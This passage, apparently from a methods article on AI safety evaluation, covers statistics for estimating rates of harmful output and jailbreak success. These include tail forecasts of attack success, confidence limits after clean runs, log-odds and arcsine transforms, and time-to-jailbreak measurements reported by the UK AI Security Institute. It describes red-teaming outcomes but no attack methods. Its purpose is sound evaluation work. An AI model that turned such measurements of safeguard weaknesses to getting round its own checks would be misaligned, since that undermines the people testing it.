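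Jones and colleagues report errors on both the ordinary probability scale and the logarithmic one, because a large error on one scale can look small on the other. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but by almost nothing in absolute terms, while a forecast of 30% when the truth is 60% is wrong by a factor of only 2 but by 30 percentage points. In the main test, all the average absolute errors were below 0.02 because the probabilities were tiny. A smaller test looked for any response that contained a telltale keyword, with probabilities estimated from repeated responses by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its log error was only 0.17, but its absolute error was 0.172, or 17 percentage points.

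The same fitted tail gives the chance of at least one harmful output when each of $n$ prompts gets one response, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This chance can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces a harmful output. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one. With 1,000 test prompts, the average log error in estimating this chance was 1.3 for the tail fit and 2.5 for the log-normal method.

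The Gumbel tail assumption rests on an analogy with how training error shrinks as models get more data, and on a general theorem that also allows two other kinds of tail. Jones and colleagues suggest testing which kind fits before each forecast, but they have not done this. They also give no uncertainty estimates, although a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

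### Where extrapolation fails

Both methods extrapolate a pattern in the test data to a larger scale, so their accuracy depends on how well that pattern holds there.

Feng and colleagues warn that a fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge used in the fit. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Even if that is true, the fit can miss a rare type of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a type that produces harmful output half the time. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect that type. Among 100,000 deployment prompts, about ten would be of this type, and at least one harmful output would be almost certain.

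The formulas treat attempts as independent draws. A person who revises a prompt after each refusal changes the probability from one attempt to the next, and someone who finds a wording that works can reuse or share it. Jones and colleagues restrict their claims to adversaries who don't adapt. The Beta model doesn't account for how fast an adaptive attacker improves, so its forecast could be much too low. If an attack narrows its search to variations on a bad idea, the forecast could be too high.

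When no prompt produces a success, the best fit in SABER moves towards $\alpha=0$ and forecasts an ASR of zero for any number of attempts. The tail method cannot be used either, since a probability of zero has a score of minus infinity. When fewer than ten prompts showed any success in 100 responses, Jones and colleagues sampled 500. Reading probabilities directly from the model avoids the problem, but it requires access to those probabilities and works only for a fixed sentence.

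An upper limit is still available. For a given ASR@n, the highest possible ASR@N occurs when all prompts have the same chance. If $u$ is an upper confidence limit for ASR@n, then for any larger $N$, with independent attempts,

$$\text{ASR@}N \le 1-(1-u)^{N/n}$$

If 400 independent prompts with one response each produce no harmful responses, the rule of three gives $u=0.75\%$, so the limit for ASR@100 is 53%. A model could pass all 400 prompts and still give a harmful answer to about half of them if someone asked each one 100 times. Testing 159 prompts 100 times each without a harmful response lowers the limit for ASR@100 to 1.9%, but the limit for ASR@1000 is still 17%. These limits need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, though the usual conditions on the prompts and the judge still apply.

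## Transforming proportions: log-odds, arcsine and log scales

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour by fitting a straight line to a transformed probability. Analysts often transform ordinary refusal and harmful-output rates too, usually to log-odds, to the logarithm of the rate or to the arcsine of its square root. They calculate averages, intervals or tests on the new scale, then convert the results back into rates.

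One reason to transform proportions is that their precision depends on the true rate. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points at a true rate of 50% but only 0.5 points at 1%. Linear regression and analysis of variance (ANOVA, which compares group averages) assume constant variance. Another reason is that a rate cannot be negative, but the textbook confidence interval can extend below zero, as it does for 3 failures in 400.

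Effects may also be closer to additive on a transformed scale. Suppose a safeguard halves the odds of harmful output. A rate of 40% falls to 25%, and a rate of 1% falls to about 0.5%. The drops are 15 and about 0.5 percentage points, but on the log-odds scale both are 0.69. A real safeguard may not work this way, so the assumption should be checked against data.

### The variance on each scale

The delta method gives the approximate variance of a transformed rate. Close to the true rate $p$, a smooth function $g$ is nearly a straight line with slope $g'(p)$, so a small error in the rate becomes an error $g'(p)$ times as large. Variances are averages of squared errors, so the slope enters squared:

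$$\text{Var}\big(g(\hat p)\big) \approx g'(p)^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

| Scale | $g(p)$ | Slope $g'(p)$ | Variance | Estimate from $k$ failures in $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $\dfrac{1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{4n}$ | $\dfrac{1}{4n}$ |
| Log-odds | $\log\dfrac{p}{1-p}$ | $\dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}$ | $\dfrac{1}{np(1-p)}$ | $\dfrac{1}{k}+\dfrac{1}{n-k}$ |
| Log rate | $\log p$ | $\dfrac{1}{p}$ | $\dfrac{1-p}{np}$ | $\dfrac{1}{k}-\dfrac{1}{n}$ |

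On the arcsine scale $p(1-p)$ cancels, and the variance depends only on the number of prompts. Statisticians call such a transformation variance-stabilising. It lets an analyst put rates of 5% and 50% into the same ANOVA without breaking the equal-variance assumption, and it supplies the standard error without any estimate of the rate. For 400 prompts, the formulas give these standard errors:

| True rate | Rate itself | Arcsine | Log-odds | Log rate |
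|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Log-odds and log rates reverse the unequal variance instead of removing it, so low rates become the noisy ones. In *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm*, an eye-tracking study, researchers converted proportions to log-odds and still found significantly different variances between their two groups in one condition.

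Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, point out that the arcsine transformation equalizes variance only when every rate comes from the same number of trials, and that the approximation is poor near 0 and 1. With 400 prompts and a true rate of 0.5%, the standard deviation on the arcsine scale is about 0.031, a quarter more than the 0.025 the formula gives. At a true rate of 0.01% it is about 0.010, because almost every run has zero failures.

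### From 12 failures in 400 to log-odds and back

Model A's 12 harmful outputs on 400 prompts have log-odds of $\ln(12/388) = -3.48$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/12+1/388} = 0.293$. Going 1.96 standard errors each way gives −4.05 to −2.90. The inverse function $e^x/(1+e^x)$ turns these limits into 1.7% and 5.2%, which are 1.3 points below and 2.2 points above the measured 3.0%. An interval calculated this way can never go below zero.

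The half-width of 0.557 on the log scale becomes a factor of $e^{0.557} = 1.75$ on the original scale, so the limits are 3% divided by 1.75 and 3% multiplied by 1.75. On the arcsine scale, a tester adds 0.049 to the transformed rate and subtracts 0.049 from it, then squares the sine of each result to get the limits.

| 95% interval | 12 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.71% to 5.21% | 0.38% to 2.63% | undefined |
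| Log rate | 1.72% to 5.24% | 0.38% to 2.65% | undefined |
| Arcsine | 1.56% to 4.89% | 0.26% to 2.21% | 0% to 0.24% |
| Wilson | 1.72% to 5.17% | 0.39% to 2.54% | 0% to 0.95% |

At 12 failures, the log-odds and log intervals are close to Wilson's, but the arcsine interval is too low. At zero failures the arcsine interval is badly wrong, even though the transform is defined there, so it is not a good basis for a safety claim. Its upper limit after a clean run of $n$ prompts is about $0.96/n$, a third of what the rule of three gives. For 400 prompts that limit is 0.24%, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.24% would pass all 400 prompts 38% of the time, so a clean run can't rule that rate out.

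### Zero failures on the log-odds scale

The log-odds of a rate of 0% are minus infinity. The common workaround is to add half a failure and half a success, which gives what statisticians call the empirical logit:

$$\log\frac{k+0.5}{n-k+0.5}$$

With 0.5 added to the counts of failures and non-failures, the log-odds for 0 failures in 400 prompts is −6.69, equivalent to a rate of about 0.12%. For 0 in 100 it is −5.30, or about 0.50%, and the difference comes entirely from the number of prompts. One failure in 400 gives −5.58, so a model with no failures on 100 prompts ranks as more harmful than a model with one failure on 400. The 95% Wald interval for 0 in 400, computed on the log-odds scale, runs from 0.008% to 1.96%, and its upper limit is more than twice the Clopper-Pearson limit.

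The distortion is worst when a tester calculates a score for each prompt from a few answers and then averages the scores. With ten answers per prompt, a prompt that never fails scores −3.04, equivalent to 4.5%. If every prompt had a true failure probability of 0.1%, the average score would convert back to about 4.6%. At 2%, it would convert back to about 5.7%, so a twentyfold difference in risk would almost disappear.

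Donnelly and Verkuilen, in *Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression*, found this kind of bias in simulations when proportions were close to 0 or 1, especially if each proportion came from very few observations. In some circumstances it also created spurious interactions, meaning false evidence that an effect differs between groups. For example, suppose a safeguard divides the odds of harmful output by ten on two models whose harmful-output rates start at 20% and 2%. The true change in log-odds is −2.30 for both. With ten answers per prompt, the average empirical logit falls by 1.39 on the first model and by 0.21 on the second, so the safeguard seems to work much better on the first.

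The Minding the Brain blog post *flattened logistic regression vs* (2016), by a researcher who uses the method, defends the pull towards 50% on the grounds that someone who gets every answer right in a handful of trials is probably not perfect. That is reasonable for memory experiments with accuracies between 60% and 100%. But for harmful-output rates, where the true value may well be one in 10,000, adding half a failure to ten answers is an enormous correction. The researcher also tried Donnelly and Verkuilen's alternative, which adds a small constant such as 0.1 to both counts inside a logistic regression. The software warned that the fit had not converged, but the estimates were almost the same as without the constant.

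Zeros cause problems for whole language models as well as for single prompts. The Stanford AIMS Lab's measurement database has results for 81 language models on the 400 HarmBench requests. The lab fits a Rasch model, which sets the log-odds of a correct (safe) response to $\theta - z$, where $\theta$ is the language model's position and $z$ is the request's difficulty. According to the lab's *HarmBench* page, one of the 81 language models gave the same kind of response to every request, so its $\theta$ is unbounded and the display puts it at the edge of the column.

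If a language model responds safely to all 400 requests, raising $\theta$ always makes the data more likely, so $\theta$ has no best estimate. The model's position at the edge of the column is a drawing convention, and two perfect models would appear there whether their true failure rates were 0.5% or 0.0005%. A table entry of 0 of 400 with its upper bound of 0.75% is more useful. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* data, with 450 prompts and 81 models, doesn't flag any model as being at the edge. A model that refuses everything still has a finite position because it gets XSTest's harmless prompts wrong.

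### Combining test sets with the double arcsine

Transformations are especially common in meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies. Pooling harmful-output rates from several prompt sets is the same kind of calculation. The usual method is to transform each rate, take the average of the transformed rates weighted by inverse variance, and convert that average back to a proportion.

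Log-odds are awkward for pooling because their variance depends on the number of failures, so a set that happens to show few failures also gets a low weight (Lin and Xu, 2020, *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*). Suppose one model has 4 failures on one set of 400 prompts and 12 on another. The plain rate is 16 in 800, or 2.0%. Pooling with weighted log-odds gives the set with 4 failures only a quarter of the total weight and produces a rate of 2.3%. The arcsine transformation gives both sets equal weight and produces 1.9%.

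The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine refines the plain version. It averages two arcsines, one slightly too low and one slightly too high:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{n+1}} + \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{n+1}}\right), \qquad \text{Var}(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{4n+2}$$

The Freeman–Tukey double-arcsine transformation has a steadier variance at low rates than the plain arcsine, and a count of zero needs no added constant. But the transformation depends on the sample size $n$, so the same observed rate gets a different score at each sample size. For example, 0 failures in 400 prompts scores 0.025, while 0 in 50 scores 0.070. The score for 0 in 50 is even higher than the 0.060 for 1 failure in 400, although its observed rate is lower.

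Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, found real medical data in which the transform reversed the order of two rates. One study had 32 cases among 16,557 people (0.193%) and another had 1 among 676 (0.148%), but their double arcsine scores were 0.0443 and 0.0464. The difference between the scores is much smaller than the second score's standard error of about 0.019. The score's dependence on sample size matters more when an analyst converts a pooled score back to a proportion, because the inverse formula requires one sample size and a pooled result has several.

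Converting a pooled Freeman-Tukey value back to a rate requires a single sample size, usually the harmonic mean of the studies' sample sizes, which small studies dominate. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis*, pooled five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal with between 29 and more than 200,000 participants. The harmonic mean was 85. The pooled rate came out as 0 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 0 to 0, although some participants were infected. With a common rate assumed, the arcsine, log-odds and logistic regression methods all gave about 1.95 per 1,000.

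The zero has a simple cause. With 85 participants, the lowest possible double arcsine score is the one for no cases, $\tfrac12\arcsin\sqrt{1/86} = 0.054$. The pooled score was 0.044, which no result from 85 people could produce. Jeong (2018), in *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation*, shows that the inverse formula still returns numbers outside its valid range, and advises setting them to 0 or 1. That makes the output tidy, but here it is the wrong answer. The result also depends heavily on the sample size that the analyst enters:

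| Sample size in the inverse | Pooled infections per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 85 (harmonic mean) | 0.00 |
| 500 | 1.08 |
| 1,254 (geometric mean) | 1.58 |
| 46,892 (arithmetic mean) | 1.94 |

Doi and Xu (2021), in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*, replied that the critics had overlooked a better inverse from 2013, which derives the sample size from the precision of the pooled result. They defended the method with the same five studies and a simulation. Röver and Friede reject this defence because the problem arises in the forward transformation, which puts rates from different sample sizes on different scales. For their pair of studies, the 2013 inverse gives a pooled rate of 0.194%, which is higher than either study's rate.

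Doi and Xu are partly right. Röver and Friede also describe four studies that all find exactly 10%, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 participants. The harmonic mean of the sample sizes is 36, and using it in the inverse gives 8.9% with an interval from 8.4% to 9.5%, which excludes the observed 10%. Using the total number of participants instead gives 10.0%. Most of the error in this example comes from the choice of sample size, and a better choice removes it. But the plain arcsine, whose inverse is $\sin^2\theta$, doesn't require that choice, so the double arcsine seems to have no clear advantage for a tester with prompt sets of 50 and 5,000. Röver and Friede consider the double arcsine well suited to a single proportion, which was its original purpose.

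### Modelling the expected rate instead

Logistic regression uses the log-odds scale without transforming any data. It assumes that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution and applies the log-odds to the expected rate:

$$k_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i$$

Here $x_i$ could be 1 for model A and 0 for model B, so $e^{\beta_1}$ is the odds ratio. The model doesn't take the logarithm of the observed rate, so a count of zero is an ordinary data point. It also handles unequal sample sizes because it uses the counts. *Analysis of categorical data from biological experiments with logistic regression* notes that a plotted proportion loses its denominator, so 4 of 10 and 400 of 1,000 look alike.

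Warton and Hui prefer logistic regression to the arcsine for this reason and two others. First, its coefficients can be interpreted as odds ratios, while a difference of 0.07 on the arcsine scale has no useful interpretation. Second, its predictions stay between 0 and 1 and always move in the same direction as the fitted line. Predictions from an arcsine model can reverse direction because the sine function does. In a study of leaf area lost during leaf expansion, the arcsine model predicted the same 0.42% loss at 5.35 and 19 days, even though its fitted line rose with time. A model of the raw percentages predicted a loss of −1.3% at 19 days.

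The psycholinguist T. Florian Jaeger similarly argued in 2008 that ANOVA can give spurious results even after the arcsine transformation. He used Inbal Arnon's data on how children process relative clauses in Hebrew. ANOVAs with and without the transformation showed an interaction between two features of the sentences, but a mixed logistic model did not. Nobody knows the true effects in this dataset, so it can't show which analysis is right.

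Modeling the expected rate can still give misleading results when failures are rare. If model A fails on 12 of 400 prompts and model B on none, the best estimate of $\beta_1$ is infinite. The Wald test, the default in most software, divides the estimate by its standard error, which is even larger, so its result is not significant. A likelihood ratio test compares how well the regression fits the data with and without $\beta_1$, and it gives a p-value of about 0.00004. Lin and Xu also warn that mixed models may not converge with fewer than about ten studies or events. The older two-step methods may still return an estimate in those cases, they add, but one with a large bias.

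In the Nepal data, the two log-odds methods gave very different estimates when the true rate was allowed to vary between studies. The weighted average of transformed rates gave 4.27 infections per 1,000, with an interval from 1.29 to 14.01. The mixed logistic model gave 1.95, with an interval from 1.78 to 2.14. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the gap to two studies with one infection and fewer than 50 people each, whose intervals on the log-odds scale were much too narrow. Their explanation for the 4.27 is convincing, but the mixed model's narrow interval is also somewhat suspect because it depends on an estimate of zero variation between studies, based on only five studies.

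### Simulations and replies

Warton and Hui tested the methods on simulated data modelled on an experiment in which researchers counted how many of 12 predatory snails from each family line drilled into a mussel. The simulations compared two groups, each with 3, 6, 12 or 24 such counts, and used 1,000 datasets for each setting. Each count is like the number of refusals or harmful outputs among 12 answers to one prompt. In half of the settings, the family lines differed in their tendency to drill, just as prompts differ in their per-prompt probability.

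When the lines did not differ, all the methods had false-positive rates near the intended 5%. When the lines differed, ordinary logistic regression gave far too many false positives, and larger samples didn't help. A mixed model with a random effect for each line did better, with false-positive rates of 5.1% to 7.3% for 12 counts per group, but the rate reached 11% for three counts. Testers who switch from the arcsine to logistic regression and ignore the grouping could therefore be worse off.

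The logistic methods detected real differences more often than the arcsine transformation in every setting. In small samples, much of this advantage came from their extra false positives. After Warton and Hui corrected for that by resampling, the mixed model's advantage was usually a modest 5–15%, and ordinary logistic regression often had less power than the arcsine with three counts per group. None of the true rates was below 5%, so the simulations don't cover the low rates of most current models.

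In *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design*, Laurencelle and Cousineau (2023) defend the arcsine transform. They use Anscombe's version, $\arcsin\sqrt{(k+3/8)/(n+3/4)}$, to build ANOPA, a full equivalent of ANOVA for proportions. Its main attraction is that the error variance, $1/(4n+2)$, is known in advance. They simulated 960 one-factor designs 500,000 times each. The false-positive rate was below 5% in small samples and rose briefly to about 6% in medium ones, and a correction factor removed nearly all of the excess.

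These results are good evidence for moderate rates, but Laurencelle and Cousineau call a proportion of 10% very small. Their rule for a sufficient sample requires only 75 prompts in total to compare two models with rates near 1%, which would produce less than one failure on average. They report that the coverage of their 95% interval always stayed between 94.2% and 95.8%, but for 400 prompts the binomial distribution gives coverage of about 98% at a true rate of 0.5% and about 91% at 0.64%. Relying on a variance known in advance is a weakness when prompts come from templates, because the formula assumes independent observations and leaves out the design effect.

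Laurencelle and Cousineau reply to Warton and Hui that logistic regression performs better only with groups of three or six, where testing makes little sense anyway. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a page for the ANOPA software, illustrates this with three successes out of three in one group and one out of three in the other. ANOPA gives a p-value of 0.11, which the page contrasts with the supposedly significant result from logistic regression.

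The example does not support the page's criticism. Warton and Hui's smallest groups each had 36 snails, in three counts of 12, rather than three yes/no results. A likelihood ratio test in a logistic regression on the page's own numbers gives a p-value of 0.051, which is not significant either. The page also attributes inflated false positives to the log-odds failing to stabilise the variance. That is a fair criticism of transformed data, but logistic regression doesn't need to stabilise the variance because it takes it from the binomial distribution.

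For the two invented models, with 12 and 4 failures on 400 prompts each, the choice between the scales matters less than the choice of test:

| Unpaired test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wald test | 0.054 |
| Logistic regression, likelihood ratio test | 0.039 |
| Arcsine, Anscombe's version | 0.042 |
| Difference in rates, bell curve | 0.043 |

Warton and Hui also found that the Wald test became too conservative as rates approached 0 or 1, and they recommend using the likelihood ratio test routinely.

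### When a transformation is still reasonable

A transformation is a sound way to draw an interval around one rate if there are at least several failures. Lin and Xu recommend the arcsine for showing individual studies in a chart, where a mixed model can't give each study its own interval. A transformation is also acceptable for quickly comparing moderate rates from equal numbers of independent prompts, though a tester who has the counts can run a logistic regression just as easily.

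Some proportions, such as a judge's estimate of what fraction of a response is harmful, don't come from counts, so logistic regression for counts doesn't apply. Warton and Hui suggest using the log-odds for such data, with the smallest non-zero value added to the top and bottom of the fraction to deal with zeros. In the leaf example that value was 0.48%, and the estimated slope depended on the constant added, so they advise trying several. Methods Blog's *Stuck between Zero and One* (2019) discusses beta regression, which models continuous proportions directly. The basic version can't handle exact zeros, which would be the value for most of a safe model's responses.

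Some researchers return to the arcsine to avoid the arbitrary constant that log-odds need for proportions of 0 and 1. In *Visual working memory-related corrective saccade biases are amplified by task demands*, a 2026 study of eye movements, the researchers had preregistered log-odds but switched to the arcsine for this reason, and they reported averages and intervals converted back into percentages. In a safety test with many zeros, the switch would only hide the problem, because the arcsine can be computed for a run with no failures but gives an upper limit that is a third of what it should be.

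## Skewed outcomes: harm scores, attempts and costs

Logistic regression is for yes-or-no outcomes, but some safety measurements are amounts, such as a judge's score for how harmful a response is, the number of attempts until a prompt first works, or the hours or money it takes to get past a model's safeguards. These amounts tend to be skewed. Most harm scores are zero, while most of the other amounts are small and a few are very large. Analysts often take logarithms to keep the largest values from dominating, which changes the quantity that the average estimates.

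### Scores, attempts and hours

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score each response to a harmful prompt with

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model labels the response as a refusal or not (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that the software rescales to 0–1. Refusals and compliant answers with no useful content both score 0.

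To check the score, five people rated responses from four models, one of which had its safety training removed so that the set would contain enough harmful answers. The median of the five ratings served as the true score for each of 1,361 responses. Even with that model included, at least 74% of the true scores must have been zero, because the errors of OpenAI's moderation filter averaged 0.197 over all responses and 0.761 over those with a true score above zero. If more than 26% of the responses had a true score above zero, the filter's errors on them alone would have pushed the overall average past 0.197.

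Because so many responses score 0, an evaluator can have a low average error while detecting almost no harmful responses. An evaluator that gave every response a 0 would have had an average error of at most 0.26, lower than that of four of the nine automated evaluators in the comparison. The moderation filter had the fourth-lowest error over all responses but the highest over the harmful ones, which is why Souly and colleagues report both figures.

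The number of attempts until the first success is also skewed. In the earlier example, where per-prompt success probabilities follow $\text{Beta}(0.4,\,4)$, half of the prompts succeed within 18 attempts, but 11% have not succeeded after 1,000.

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measure safeguards by how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. One took 10 minutes to break and the other more than 7 hours, roughly a 40-fold difference. The time also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In April 2026, AISI needed six hours to break the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5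 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### What an average of logs estimates

Averaging logarithms and converting the result back gives the geometric mean. If one system takes 10 minutes to break and another takes 7 hours, the geometric mean is 65 minutes and the arithmetic mean is 215 minutes. Breaking both takes 430 minutes, twice the arithmetic mean, so the arithmetic mean is the right one for totals. The geometric mean describes a typical value in terms of ratios.

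The gap between the two means grows with the spread. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the times are log-normal, and

$$\text{median} = \text{geometric mean} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

For a lognormal distribution with $\sigma = 1.5$, the mean is $e^{1.125} \approx 3.1$ times the median. If the median search takes two hours, the mean search time is more than six hours.

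The difference between two average logs is the log of the ratio of the geometric means, so it can point in the opposite direction from the difference in arithmetic means when the spreads differ. Suppose the time to break a model is log-normal, with a median of 1 hour and $\sigma = 1.5$ for one model, and a median of 2 hours and $\sigma = 0.5$ for another. The second model looks twice as hard to break on the log scale, but its mean time is 2.3 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for the first.

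With a spread of 1.5, two searches of the same system would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 8% of the time, so a single search gives little information. AISI's 40-fold figure compares only two searches, so chance could explain part of it. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, and the details support that explanation, since the quick break used a publicly known weakness and the slow one required a new attack.

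### Converting logs back to hours

If a regression predicts log hours, taking the exponential of its prediction gives a geometric mean, which underestimates average hours. This error is called retransformation bias. Multiplying by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance on the log scale, corrects it for log-normal data, but that factor can be badly wrong when the logs aren't normally distributed.

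In 1983 Naihua Duan proposed a correction that needs no bell curve, known as the smearing estimate. The analyst fits the regression $\log Y_i = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$, takes the exponential of every residual $\hat\varepsilon_i$, and multiplies the prediction by their average:

$$\widehat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid x] = e^{x\hat\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\hat\varepsilon_i}$$

For example, suppose three searches take 1, 4 and 16 hours on one model and 4, 8 and 16 hours on another. The geometric means are 4 and 8 hours. The exponentials of the residuals are ¼, 1 and 4 for the first model and ½, 1 and 2 for the second, and their average over all six searches is 1.46. Multiplying the geometric means by this average gives corrected estimates of 5.8 and 11.7 hours, but the actual averages are 7.0 and 9.3.

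The estimates are inaccurate because the correction assumes that the residuals have the same spread everywhere, but the first model's times vary more. Using a separate factor for each model, 1.75 and 1.17, reproduces the actual averages exactly, but then the log transformation adds nothing. Smearing is more useful in a regression with several predictors and a fairly even residual spread.

### Zeros and the choice of units

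The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts of scores with many zeros often use $\log(1+Y)$ or $\text{arcsinh}(Y) = \log(Y+\sqrt{1+Y^2})$. Both equal 0 at zero and behave like a logarithm for large values. Chen and Roth (2023) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that neither gives a percentage effect. If a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, the effect on the transformed scale can take any size, depending on the units of $Y$.

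Suppose model A scores 50 out of 100 on 10% of prompts and model B scores 20 on 20% of prompts, and both score zero on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nonzero scores would be 0.5 and 0.2.

| Average over all prompts | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score, 0–100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | A |
| $\log(1+\text{score})$, 0–100 | 0.393 | 0.609 | B |
| $\log(1+\text{score})$, 0–1 | 0.041 | 0.036 | A |
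| $\text{arcsinh}(\text{score})$, 0–100 | 0.461 | 0.738 | B |
| $\text{arcsinh}(\text{score})$, 0–1 | 0.048 | 0.040 | A |

Each model's behaviour is the same in every row. With $\log(1+\text{score})$, the two models tie when the scale runs from 0 to 2.5, and their ranking depends on whether the maximum of the tester's scale is above or below 2.5.

The reversal happens because of the step from zero to a positive score. On the 0–100 scale, going from 0 to 20 adds 3.04 to the logarithm and going from 20 to 50 adds only 0.89, so the comparison depends mostly on how often harm occurs. On the 0–1 scale, the same steps add 0.18 and 0.22. Chen and Roth show that multiplying every outcome by a large factor $a$ shifts the difference between two groups by about $\log a$ times the difference in their shares of non-zero outcomes. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–10,000 scale raises B's lead by 0.453,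 close to the predicted $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.461$. As $a$ grows, the test statistic also approaches the one for the share of non-zero scores, so a significance test meant to compare severity ends up comparing frequency.

Changing the constant doesn't help, because using $\log(c+Y)$ instead of $\log(1+Y)$ has the same effect on differences as dividing the scores by $c$. Ratings from 1 to 5 have the same problem. They contain no zeros, but a rating of 1 means no harm, and the logarithm of the rating is $\log(1+4s)$, where $s$ is the harm score on a 0-to-1 scale. With those ratings, B ranks slightly worse (0.118 against 0.110).

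Chen and Roth re-ran the analyses in ten *American Economic Review* papers that had used arcsinh, after multiplying each outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. The estimated effect changed by more than 100% in five papers. It changed by less than 10% in only three, and in those the treatment barely affected the share of zeros. The same algebra applies to harm scores, whose units are more arbitrary than dollars.

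Poisson regression avoids the problem when the goal is a percentage. It models the logarithm of the *expected* score, allows zeros, and estimates the ratio of the two means, which is 1.25 on any scale. A tester who wants small scores to count for more can instead explicitly choose a value for the step from zero, as Chen and Roth suggest. For these two models, B is worse only if going from 0 to 20 matters more than going from 20 to 50. With $\log(1+Y)$, the choice of units settles that judgement about harm.

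### Comparing plain means

The mean score is often the right estimand because it is proportional to total harm if each point on the scale represents the same amount of harm. The bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two models' mean scores without assuming a normal distribution. The tester repeatedly resamples prompts, or whole templates, keeping each prompt's two scores together, and computes the difference between the means each time. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the limits of the 95% interval.

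With 400 prompts and no correlation between the two models' scores, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.85 points. The true gap is 1.0, so a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 2.7. Detecting this gap with 80% power would take about 2,270 prompts.

The bootstrap can only resample scores that occurred, which makes it unreliable in small skewed samples. Suppose 10% of prompts score 5, 1% score 100 and the rest score 0, for a true mean of 1.5. In 61% of tests with 50 prompts, no prompt scores 100. The resamples then contain no score of 100 either, and the interval usually ends near 1.0. More than half of the nominal 95% intervals from tests of this size end below the true mean, which makes the model look safer than it is.

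Taking logarithms doesn't recover rare high scores that the sample missed. A simple check is to apply the rule of three to the worst score. If none of 50 prompts scores 100, up to about 6% of similar prompts could still do so, which would add up to about 6 points to the mean. If this possible increase is much larger than the width of the bootstrap interval, the test has too few prompts to estimate the mean.

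### How often, then how bad

A two-part model separates frequency from severity:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = P(Y>0)\times \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y>0]$$

1. Model whether each score is above zero, for example with logistic regression.
2. Model the size of the score using only the responses above zero. If this step uses logarithms, apply the smearing correction before converting back.
3. Multiply the two predictions to get the average score.
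4. Bootstrap the whole procedure to get an interval for the product.

For A the parts are 10% and 50 points, and for B they are 20% and 20 points. With 400 prompts per model, the 10-point gap in frequency is four times its standard error, so the test detects a clear difference that comparing the means would probably miss. It also shows how the models differ, which the averages of 5 and 4 do not.

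The severity part is easy to misread because it averages only nonzero scores, which can come from different prompts for each model. Suppose an old model scores 10 on a tenth of prompts, 90 on another tenth and zero on the rest. A new safeguard blocks all the responses that scored 10 and changes nothing else. Average severity rises from 50 to 90, even though no response became more harmful, and the overall mean falls from 10 to 9. Chen and Roth raise the same objection to reading the severity part of a two-part model as a causal effect.

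Comparing only the outcomes above zero is hard to do fairly when each person in an experiment either gets the treatment or doesn't, because nobody can observe who would have had an outcome above zero both ways. A safety tester can send the same prompt to both models and compare severity on the prompts where both score above zero, as long as the report also gives the number of prompts where only one does. Chance still affects which prompts fall into each group, so several responses per prompt make the comparison more reliable.

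### Graded labels

Averaging scores assumes that the distance between grades has a meaning. A response rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but perhaps not twice as bad. Ordinal models use only the order. The most common one, the proportional odds model, describes the odds of reaching each grade $k$ or higher:

$$\log\frac{P(Y\ge k)}{P(Y<k)} = \theta_k + \beta x$$

Here $x$ is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, each grade has its own baseline $\theta_k$, and $e^{\beta}$ is a single odds ratio that applies at every grade. If the old model gives partly harmful or worse answers to 10% of prompts and fully harmful answers to 3%, an odds ratio of 2 raises these shares to 18.2% and 5.8%. Changing the units of the grades or taking their logarithms does not change the fit, because their order stays the same.

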